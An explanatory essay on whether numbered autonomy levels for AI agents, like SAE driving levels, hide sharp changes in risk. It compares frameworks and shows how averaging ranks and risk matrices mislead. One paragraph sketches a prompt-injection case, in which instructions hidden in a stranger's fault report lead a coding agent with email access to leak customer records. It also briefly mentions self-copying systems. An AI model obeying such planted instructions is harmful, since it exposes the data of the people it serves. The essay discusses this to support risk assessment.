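# Do Graded Autonomy Levels Hide Discontinuities in AI Agent Risk?

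## What are autonomy levels, and who uses them?

Autonomy levels are numbered categories that rank machines by how much they do without human involvement. Engineers have ranked machines this way since the 1970s, first remote-controlled undersea vehicles and later medical robots, aircraft and cars. The best-known ranking has six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). In the past few years, researchers and industry bodies have proposed similar levels for AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites.

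A software developer asks a coding agent on their computer to repair a fault in a payment service. The agent plans the repair, edits files and runs tests without checking back. It also has credentials for the company's cloud account, but it stops and waits for the developer's approval before running any command that would use them.

The coding agent's level depends on the scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents from 1 to 5 by the role left to the user. The coding agent is at Level 4 because it turns to its user only when it hits an obstacle or needs approval. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes a six-level scheme for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The agent is at Level 3 of that scheme because it makes its own decisions within set boundaries and consults a person when it reaches them. *Agents of Chaos*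 (2026), a study of agents that send email, run shell commands and manage files, places those agents at Level 2 of a scale from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025). Level 3 on that scale requires an agent to notice when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over control. The coding agent would probably also be at Level 2, since someone else set the limits at which it stops. A scale based on the range of possible actions would put it at or near the top, because an agent that can write and run code can do almost anything software can do.

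Now suppose the developer changes one setting so that the agent must wait for a keypress before every command. The agent drops to Level 1 on Reavis's scheme. It also drops on Feng and colleagues' scheme, but how far is less clear, because approval before each action is typical of their Level 1, but at that level the user also does the planning. Its position on the ladder of possible actions stays the same.

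### The basic terms

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that the leading companies still define the term differently. The coding agent fits both OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's definition, which requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use.

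Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person choosing, approving or checking its actions. Capability is what a system can do if people let it. A more capable system can have less autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but whose only tool is a calculator. It has a lot of autonomy but very little capability. A much more capable agent has less autonomy if it stops to ask its user for feedback.

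Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. One measure, which Lassiter and Bent take from work by Rabanser and colleagues, multiplies the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches. A minor breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a medium breach in 2 tasks out of 100 scores 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. An agent that commits a serious breach in 1 task out of 100 gets the same score.

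Finally, autonomy levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that their numbers give only rank. Similarly, the third-place runner in a race may finish one second or one hour behind the runner-up. So readers can't infer from the numbers alone that Level 4 involves twice the autonomy of Level 2, or that the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the same size as the step from Level 3 to Level 4.

### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

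Discussions of autonomy levels usually start with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). It dealt with undersea vehicles whose mechanical arms and sensors a person operated from a distance, often through murky water and over a poor link. It made sense for the operator to hand the computer a short routine job, such as unscrewing a nut, and take back the arm afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of sharing work in this way. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scale as running from level 1, where the human makes and carries out every decision, to level 10, where the computer acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to.

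SAE International, the automotive engineers' society, later set out the six driving levels in its standard J3016: no automation, driver assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Regulators, manufacturers and insurers adopted these terms, and most later autonomy scales for AI openly borrow from them.

One of them came from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, set out to classify progress towards artificial general intelligence, and hoped that their framework would be useful "in an analogous way to the levels of autonomous driving". They ranked performance, generality and autonomy separately. Their autonomy ladder begins at 0, where a human does everything, and then describes the part that the AI plays:

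1. a tool, which automates minor sub-tasks under full human control
2. a consultant, which takes on a substantive role but only when a human calls on it
3. a collaborator, on an equal footing with the human
4. an expert, which drives the work while the human gives guidance or does sub-tasks
5. an agent, which is fully autonomous

(This last sense of "agent" is narrower than the ordinary one. Most products sold as AI agents are nowhere near it.)

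Morris and colleagues attached example risks to the levels, and these differ in kind more than in amount, which makes them hard to compare on a single scale. Lassiter and Bent list loss of skills through over-reliance at level 1, targeted manipulation at level 2, one-sided emotional attachment at level 3 and mass displacement of workers at level 4. Morris and colleagues also held that greater capability makes new ways of working with AI possible but doesn't determine which one people choose, a point the Montreal AI Ethics Institute discusses in its summary of the paper.

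### The five user roles

Feng and colleagues based their scheme on that last point. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after what the user does, whereas Morris and colleagues named theirs after what the AI does. The words the two scales share therefore appear in a different order. For example, "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of the older scale, but to the user at Level 3 of the newer one.

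| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, or suggests actions and waits | Plan and run the whole task; accept or refuse each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and the agent's output; take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
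| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Give preferences, request changes, pause the work | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4. Approver | Does everything except where it hits an obstacle or needs consent | Choose in advance which actions need approval; approve or reject; supply passwords | Devin |
| 5. Observer | Plans and does everything | Read the activity logs; press an emergency off switch | Voyager |

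In their example, the model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At Level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. At Level 2 the two divide the work, and when the agent finds an article behind a paywall, the user decides whether to try to get it. At Level 3 the agent proposes a plan and asks for advice on which literature to pursue. The user can comment on its document but can no longer simply take over. At Level 4 the agent shows the user its plan only for information. It picks a format for the report and asks the user to approve or reject it, whereas the Level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report. At Level 5 the agent delivers the finished report without asking any questions.

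Feng and colleagues conclude from this that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and the environment in which it works. That seems right as an account of what developers can choose. The keypress setting on the coding agent is such a choice, and it doesn't make the agent less skilled. But their proposed test for measuring autonomy separates it less cleanly from capability. The test starts the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on, until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level. A weak agent will need more help than a strong one, so the measured level depends partly on capability and could differ from the level at which the developer actually lets the agent run.

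They also concede that neighbouring levels need not differ much in risk. Their example is earning money unaided, an ability that some company safety policies treat as a warning sign. They judge a Level 5 agent that can do this to be about as risky as a Level 4 agent that can do it after one click of approval from its user.

### What different ladders measure

The coding agent received such different numbers because the schemes measure different things. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares several scales. The rough outline below covers four of them, leaving out level 0. The first is for medical robots, the second comes from Simmler and Frischknecht's work on human oversight, the third from the evaluation group METR, and the fourth from the software company LangChain.

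| Level | Who decides (medical robots) | Who approves (human oversight) | How long the task lasts (METR) | How wide the choice of actions is (LangChain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human, with the robot's assistance | Human decides, with advice from the AI | A few minutes | One call to a language model |
| 2 | Human, who hands over discrete tasks | Human approves each action | Several minutes | Several model outputs in a chain; a human specifies the action |
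| 3 | Human selects the plan and oversees it | AI acts unless a human vetoes | Up to a few hours | Model makes a single choice from a human's list |
| 4 | Robot, under human oversight | AI acts, then informs a human | A day | Model chooses steps and actions from a human's list |
| 5 | Robot | AI acts independently | A week or a month | Model chooses steps and actions without limit |

An agent that spends a day on a task but needs a person's consent for each action is correctly rated level 2 in the second column and level 4 in the third. The third column arguably measures capability, since it is based on how long a job the system can finish, and the fourth does not indicate whether anybody is watching.

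Real software shows the same split. Cihon and colleagues had three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making agents, and score each on several attributes. One application, GPT-Academic, scored at the top for the actions it could take and its access to the surrounding computer, but at the bottom for independence from its user, because it always consulted the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers reached 0.65 on how the applications kept humans involved but only 0.30 on what actions the applications could take, partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in the toolkit's settings.

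### What the levels are for

Cihon and colleagues give three reasons to measure autonomy. Measuring it helps people assess how an agent might affect those who deal with it, helps organisations choose safeguards before deployment, and helps settle who is responsible for any harm. Feng and colleagues add that autonomy levels can be used in design, and suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or environment.

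Reavis would tie the level to a company's chain of command. A business owner could authorise a Level 1 agent, a formal review board would have to approve a Level 3 agent, and Level 4 would need a senior executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review. Reavis presents this as an unfinished proposal, but other schemes are already in use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 widely used agents on the five user roles. Chat assistants mostly fell between Levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Many products spanned several levels. ChatGPT Agent covered Levels 2 to 4, and on business platforms, an agent that users built at Level 1 or 2 often ran at Levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

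*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) also uses the five roles, as part of a method for companies to sort their own agents into three risk tiers. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. The level is only one input, though. A top score on any of twelve other questions, such as how sensitive the data is or whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, puts an agent in the high tier whatever its level. The coding agent's Level 4 alone would suggest medium risk, but Liu and colleagues expect any coding assistant with access to cloud systems to belong in the high tier.

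Reavis says that autonomy alone does not determine risk, since Level 3 freedom over easily reversed actions differs from Level 3 freedom over payments. Most people who use levels still assume that risk rises with the level, other things being equal. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Their levels rise as users and developers specify less of what an agent does, and they see risk rising with the level.

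Even if that ordering is correct, it doesn't establish how much risk each step adds. The move from Level 1 to Level 2 might add about as much risk as the move from Level 4 to Level 5, or a hundredth as much. Risk might also jump at certain points, such as when people stop supervising an agent or when a system can copy itself faster than anyone removes the copies. Whether it does, and whether a numbered level would reveal the jump, are empirical questions.

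## How can a ranked scale hide a sharp change in risk?

People use "discontinuity" loosely for several kinds of sharp change. Separating them makes it easier to see how a ranked scale can hide them.

### Jumps, steep rises and tipping points

A jump is a true discontinuity: an arbitrarily small change in one input changes risk by a large amount. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices but sends every payment of $1,000 or more to an employee, who spots 95% of the fraudulent ones. A fraudulent invoice for $1,000 then costs the company $50 on average. A fraudulent invoice for $999.99 costs it the full $999.99, because nobody looks. One cent changes the expected loss about twentyfold. Rules often produce jumps, since a rule can switch at an exact value. (Some inputs, such as a permission, have only two settings. For those, "arbitrarily small" has no clear meaning, and the useful question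 is how much risk changes when someone flips the setting.)

A steep rise in risk is fast but continuous. Suppose instead that the employee can properly read 50 payments an hour, whatever their size, and that the rest go through unread. If the agent makes 50 payments an hour, the employee reads them all. At 60, 17% go through unread. Each extra payment adds little to the unread share, but doubling the agent's speed to 100 payments an hour leaves half of them unread.

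A tipping point is a value at which long-run behaviour changes in kind. Suppose 100 people receive a chain letter and each passes it on to 0.9 new people on average. The next round has 90 recipients, the one after that 81, and the letter dies out after reaching about 1,000 people in total. If the average is 1.1, the next round has 110 recipients and the fiftieth has about 11,700, as long as there are still new people to receive it. (Epidemiologists' name for this average is the reproduction number, and it matters again for software that copies itself.)

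A steep rise, a jump and a tipping point call for different precautions. Regular measurement gives some warning of a steep rise, because the early part of the climb is visible. It gives no warning of a jump, so the company has to know where its own rules switch. Near a tipping point, short-run measurements can be falsely reassuring. After one round, the two chain letters have reached 90 and 110 new people, which looks like a minor difference.

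### What the numbers on a ladder permit

The usual account of how ranks may be used comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether it was possible to measure human sensation, without agreeing. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) thought the dispute was mainly about the meaning of "measurement", and sorted scales into four types.

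| Scale | What one can establish | Renumbering that leaves the scale intact | Statistics it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any, if different things keep different numbers | Number of cases, most common class | Footballers' numbers |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in centigrade |
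| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Coefficient of variation | Length, weight |

The table rests on the principle that a conclusion should hold under any legitimate change of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, where inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so nothing important should depend on which one a person uses. On an ordinal scale, every renumbering that keeps the order is equally legitimate, so autonomy levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40.

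A group of three agents all at level 3 has an average level of 3, and so does a group with agents at levels 1, 3 and 5. After the renumbering, the first group still averages 3 but the second averages 14.7. The average therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of labels as well as on the agents.

To see what this can conceal, suppose that harm per thousand tasks follows one of two patterns. Both fit the same five levels.

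| Level | Harm if the steps are even | Harm if the last step is sharp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 200 |

If each agent does a thousand tasks and the steps are even, each group causes 9 units of harm, and the average level is a fair guide to harm. If the last step is sharp, the three agents at level 3 cause 4.5 units and the mixed group causes 202.5, which is 45 times as much. The median, which Stevens permits for ranked scales, doesn't help either, because it is level 3 for both groups.

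Psychologists routinely broke the rule by averaging ordinal scores, and Stevens allowed this "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because the results were often fruitful. But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Statisticians have argued about his scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use it to choose statistical methods ignore the classic criticisms of it. The example above doesn't depend on the outcome of that argument, because it needs only unequal steps, and nobody has established that the steps are equal for AI agents.

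### Four ways of hiding a sharp change

A ranked scale can hide a sharp change in risk most simply when readers assume that its steps are equal. Evenly spaced labels and table rows encourage this assumption, and people are more likely to do arithmetic with numbered levels than with named ones. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that people will multiply 3 by 2 even though they would never multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact". People can also misjudge the steps when the underlying quantity is measured on a ratio scale. Krisper's example is driving speed, which people perceive as a linear risk factor although the risk grows with the square of speed or faster.

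Risk can also change sharply within a level, so that an agent's rating stays the same. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for how banks and other financial firms could keep track of their agents, includes a five-point autonomy scale. An agent is at level 2 if its actions go ahead after a timeout unless a human intervenes, but the definition doesn't specify the length of the timeout. An attentive employee could stop most bad payments with a ten-minute timeout, but almost none with a one-second timeout. Both settings are level 2, so a firm could switch from one to the other without changing anything in its records.

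Risk can also change sharply because of a combination of properties, some of which the ladder doesn't measure. Suppose the payment service's coding agent can read customer records and also reads fault reports submitted by strangers. A stranger can hide instructions in a report, but if the agent can't send data outside the company, the stranger can't use it to steal the records. If the developer then lets the agent send email, the theft becomes possible, even though the developer still approves the same actions and the agent's autonomy level is unchanged. The email permission would be much less dangerous in an agent that couldn't read customer records.

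Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about far larger harms. They attribute the danger from autonomous AI to a combination of properties, including capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and weak safeguards. They warn against multiplying these factors into one universal formula, because how much each one matters depends on the route to harm. For example, a person can do severe damage with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

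Finally, a ranked scale can hide a sharp change in risk when people multiply or average its ranks into a score. The main critique of this practice concerns risk matrices, tables that combine a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it is. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, or give the smaller risk the higher rating.

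Krisper retells an example of this reversal from Cox's work. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small spill's severity would count as negligible, so it would be rated a medium risk and the large spill a high one. Over a week, however, the small spills add up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the large spill.

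Risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox calls them "worse than useless" for some such cases. Suppose likelihood and severity are each rated from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so its overall rating is low. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is high on one, so its overall rating is medium. Yet the expected harm is 0.14 for the first and 0.035 for the second. If every hazard has a likelihood and severity that add up to 0.75, as these do, every medium-rated hazard is a smaller risk than every low-rated one, so a coin toss would rank them better than the matrix does.

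### Scoring agents by multiplication

Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring rule shows how this applies to AI agents. They rate an agent's potential impact (I) from 1 to 10 and its autonomy (A) from 1 to 5, and add a tool score (T) that they cap at 20:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

An agent that scores 28.5 or more belongs to Tier 1, the most closely controlled. One that scores at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 is in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. For a given impact, every step in autonomy adds the same amount, 0.6 × I. One of the 17 agents in their simulated inventory carries out trades. It has an impact of 10 and a tool score of 13, so its score depends on its autonomy as follows:

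| Autonomy | Human role | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | May intervene before a timeout | 17.2 | 2 |
| 3 | Reviews action logs daily | 23.2 | 2 |
| 4 | Sees only the exceptions | 29.2 | 1 |
| 5 | Reviews no individual actions | 35.2 | 1 |

The end of all review of individual trades adds 6 points, exactly as much as the move from a timeout to a daily log review. It doesn't change the tier. Perhaps those two steps really are equally risky, but the formula assumes this and Narayanan and Nagaraj offer no measurements to support it. (The table leaves out autonomy 1 because their definition of impact 10 already requires that no human confirms the action. So the two factors partly measure the same thing.)

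Tools raise a similar problem. Narayanan and Nagaraj see a difference in kind between the risks of read-only agents and those of agents that can place trades. In the tool part of the score, however, the first tool for making irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, adds just 2 points out of a possible 38, the same as ten tools for reading internal data. The impact rating should also rise when an agent gains such a tool, so the full score could increase much more. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool score so that an agent with dozens of harmless read-only tools doesn't end up near the top tier.

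The practice extends beyond banking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's framework that multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and observability into a risk score from 1 to 64 but doesn't make clear how the company arrives at those ratings. Multiplying ranks can be harmless if nobody treats the product as a quantity. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) ranks likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 each and uses their product only to look up low, medium or high in a table. A list of the nine combinations would give the same results without suggesting that a 6 is twice as bad as a 3, though it could still put very different risks in one category.

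Some designers have noticed that an average can hide a dangerous property. In the risk classification by Liu and colleagues, a typical decision-support system averages 1.42 across twelve questions, below the 1.5 at which an average alone would indicate medium risk. It still goes into the high tier because it handles regulated data and so scores a 3 on data sensitivity. Liu and colleagues hold that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". This rule keeps the dangerous property visible, but it makes the tiers less useful for telling agents apart. Of their seven example types of agent, four land in the high tier, three in the medium tier and none in the low tier. The tiers would still hide a sharp difference between two agents rated high.

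*AURA* (2025), another scoring method for agents, keeps the average but adds a measure of concentration, so that users can tell when one or two items account for most of a low score. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) try to fix the matrix used for public hazard warnings. Their version starts from probabilistic forecasts, which weather agencies have. Krisper would rather replace matrices with estimates of risk as ranges of actual quantities. That is better where data exist, but many harms from AI agents don't have such data yet, and a made-up probability is no better than a rank.

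### Who assumes that risk grows smoothly?

Few people who write about autonomy levels say that risk grows by equal steps. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* comes close when it places agents on "a sliding scale" and concludes that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". But it also treats the top level, where an agent writes and runs its own code, as different in kind. At the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can build in protections such as blocking contact with third parties. At the top level, the agent can create breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues want to "isolate this level of autonomy as particularly problematic", which is an argument for a sharp change in risk at that level.

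They reached these conclusions by collecting and sorting statements about agents from surveys, case studies and news articles. At most, this method can support the claim that risk rises with autonomy. It can't show how much risk rises between levels, or whether it jumps at the top. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) repeats the claim that risk increases with autonomy, but it cites earlier work and adds no independent measurement.

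Liu and colleagues write that higher levels "demand correspondingly more rigorous governance controls". The word "correspondingly" suggests that controls tighten in proportion to the level, but Liu and colleagues treat Levels 3 and 4 alike in their own tiers.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. Their survey covers agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, and ranks them from read-only assistants to systems that detect and repair faults unaided. Their design rule is that "autonomy raises failure severity", which they call "qualitative rather than an empirical measurement". They expect the nature of the risk to change when an agent first gets tools that execute changes, rather than only read data or propose changes for someone else to make.

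They found 13 operational systems to compare: one read-only assistant, seven that diagnose faults, and five that can propose or make limited changes. None demonstrated broad, independently checked operation at the top level, so the sample can't be used to estimate how much risk changes at the step up to that level.

Most level schemes only rank their levels, without implying that risk grows smoothly from one to the next. The assumption of equal steps comes in later, when someone turns the levels into a score, and it then affects which agents get the strictest controls.

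### Sharp changes that come from the measure

The opposite mistake is to treat a sharp change produced by the measurement as a sharp change in the world. Suppose a task has eight steps and an agent has to get all of them right. If its chance of success at each step is p, regardless of what happened at the others, its chance of completing the task is p⁸. The last column below shows the chance of completing the task if the agent notices its failures and can retry each step once, with the same chance of success.

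| Success at each step | Success at all eight | With one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 47% |
| 80% | 17% | 72% |
| 90% | 43% | 92% |
| 97% | 78% | 99% |

Between the first row and the last, success at each step rises by less than half, while success at the whole task without retries rises almost fourteenfold. The rise is steep but smooth. Moving p from 90% to 90.1% moves the result only from 43.0% to 43.4%. But a small test can make the rise look like a jump. An agent with a 6% chance of success has a better than even chance of failing all ten trials. A tester who records 0% for this agent and 78% for its successor could easily conclude that the ability appeared suddenly.

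AI researchers had this argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. This worried people concerned with safety because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

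Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these changes came from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, the score behaves much like p⁸. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct one, the sudden improvement became gradual. Larger tests also showed that small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or nearly so. Wei and colleagues had themselves said that strict scoring might hide steady progress.

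Later work did not fully support either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance level until prediction error fell below a certain value, and continuous scoring did not remove this threshold. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends partly on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer, which is hard to forecast from scale. The score can therefore be hard to predict even when the model's underlying progress is smooth.

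Both all-or-nothing and gradual measures are useful for assessing risk. If a break-in takes eight steps, an agent that completes only seven does the victim little harm, so the danger depends on the chance of completing all eight. The rise in that chance from 6% to 78% is therefore a real rise in danger, even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. The success rate on individual steps is more useful as an early warning, because it has already reached 70% when the full attack still nearly always fails.

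## Did the driving automation levels mislead people?

Carmakers, regulators and journalists have used SAE's driving automation levels since 2014, long enough for researchers to study how people understand them. Many drivers misjudge what their cars can do. Surveys provide stronger evidence linking this to brand names such as Autopilot than to the levels, though critics of the levels also have reasonable arguments.

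### How a feature gets its level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021 edition) bases a feature's level on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to what happens there, and who takes over if the system can't continue (the fallback). The level also depends on whether the system works only in set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain.

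| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

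Suppose something falls off a lorry on the motorway. In the car behind, a Level 1 feature might control the speed while the driver steers, and a Level 2 feature would control both speed and steering. With either, the driver has to notice the object and react, perhaps without any warning from the car. A Level 3 feature has to respond to the object without the driver's help, and the person in the driver's seat may be looking elsewhere. That person must still take over when the car asks, or when the car has an obvious fault such as broken suspension. With a Level 4 feature, nobody has to take over. If the person has fallen asleep by the time the motorway ends, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

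Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 adds a second control function, but the driver must still watch the road. That duty ends at Level 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told SAE International in a 2021 interview that the committee wanted "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5. SAE's public chart marks that line by colouring one group blue and the other green, as Truckinginfo reported in *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart*. SAE therefore made the change visible, but a level number quoted without the chart doesn't show it.

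A level belongs to a feature, not to a whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The manufacturer assigns each level according to what it designed the feature to do, because SAE doesn't think any set of tests could determine the level. Actual behaviour doesn't change the level, so someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still counts as the person ready to take over.

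Small differences in design can also change the level without visibly affecting the car. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If someone in a control room steers it past with a joystick, the car is at Level 3. If that person only sends instructions and the car steers itself, it is at Level 4.

### Does a higher number mean a better car?

In section 8.3 of the 2021 text, SAE describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal" and denies that the numbers rank merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. In Stevens's terms, that would make them like footballers' numbers, which are used only to identify players.

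SAE is right that a higher level does not mean a more sophisticated system. Level 4 shuttles have carried passengers around airports for decades on enclosed tracks, where very little can get in their way. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE explains that how the person and the system divide the work is separate from the conditions in which the system can do its share, and that it combined the two "for simplicity". An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has to include those conditions as well as the level.

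The denial is less convincing about order. At each level, the system does everything it did at the previous level plus one thing more, so under the same conditions the levels do rank how much of the driving the system takes over. If the numbers were only labels, like those on football shirts, SAE could swap 2 and 4 without confusion, but its own references to the "lower two levels" and "upper three levels" would then no longer make sense. At the end of the same document, SAE also lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among the features it added to an earlier German scheme.

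The levels rank only the system's share of the driving, not safety. SAE warns readers not to conclude that a feature is unsafe because it doesn't meet the definition of a higher level.

### What surveys found about the categories

*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, is the most direct test of the categories. The researchers, from MIT and Consumer Reports, ran online surveys in July 2018 and analysed responses from 292 car owners with at least five years' driving experience. They gave 111 of the owners SAE's names and definitions, and gave the other 181 simpler wording they had written for consumers.

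For each category, respondents ticked which of four jobs they would still have to do: brake and accelerate, steer, monitor the environment, and respond in an emergency. They earned a point for each job they correctly ticked or left blank, so the top score was 4. Respondents averaged 2.77, compared with the 2 expected from random guessing.

| Simpler name | Closest SAE level | Average score | Score with SAE's wording |
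|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Technology | 0 | 3.1 | Higher |
| Assisted Driving | 1 | 3.5 | Lower |
| Supervised Driving | 2 | 2.6 | About the same |
| Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 3 | 2.5 | Lower |
| Conditional Self-Driving | 4 | 1.6 | Higher |
| Driverless | 5 | 3.1 | About the same |

People were best at telling the extremes apart. They did worst on Conditional Self-Driving, where a car drives itself in limited conditions, and scored below the coin-tosser. But the right answer there was presumably to tick nothing. If so, every mistake meant expecting to do a job that the car would do, which is fairly safe. (Some people may also have been thinking of the rest of the journey, when they would have to drive.) The scores count mistakes without weighting them by danger. Someone who wrongly believes that a Level 2 car will respond in an emergency could die as a result, but that mistake also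 loses just one point.

Simpler wording did significantly better than SAE's in two categories, significantly worse in two, and made no clear difference in the other two. If engineering jargon were the main problem, plain language should have improved scores in all six. It seems more likely that the middle categories are hard to understand under any name. Seppelt and colleagues suggested that a simple split between "driving" and "riding" might suit consumers better.

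The sample was not typical of drivers. The average age was over 60, and the researchers recruited people through notices on university websites. A more basic limit is that respondents saw names, such as "Partial Driving Automation", and definitions, but no level numbers. So the survey is evidence that people find the categories confusing, but it didn't test whether numbering them makes the confusion worse.

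A later survey by the research company J.D. Power, with partners that included an MIT research group, is even harder to interpret. It asked drivers to choose the best of seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". Drivers who thought they knew more about the technology did worse. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the question in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for very different things. It also reserves "full" automation for Level 5, yet J.D. Power accepted a description of Level 4 as correct, so on Koopman's account it marked some drivers right who were wrong by SAE's definitions.

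### Confusion from brand names

The effect of brand names is easier to test, because several carmakers sell Level 2 features under different names. If people's beliefs vary with the name, the level can't explain the variation, since all the features are Level 2.

In *What's in a Name?*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh (2020) gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of Level 2 features, without saying what the features did, and asked which behaviours would be safe while using them. Of those asked about Autopilot, Tesla's feature, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other four names, the figure was 33% or lower.

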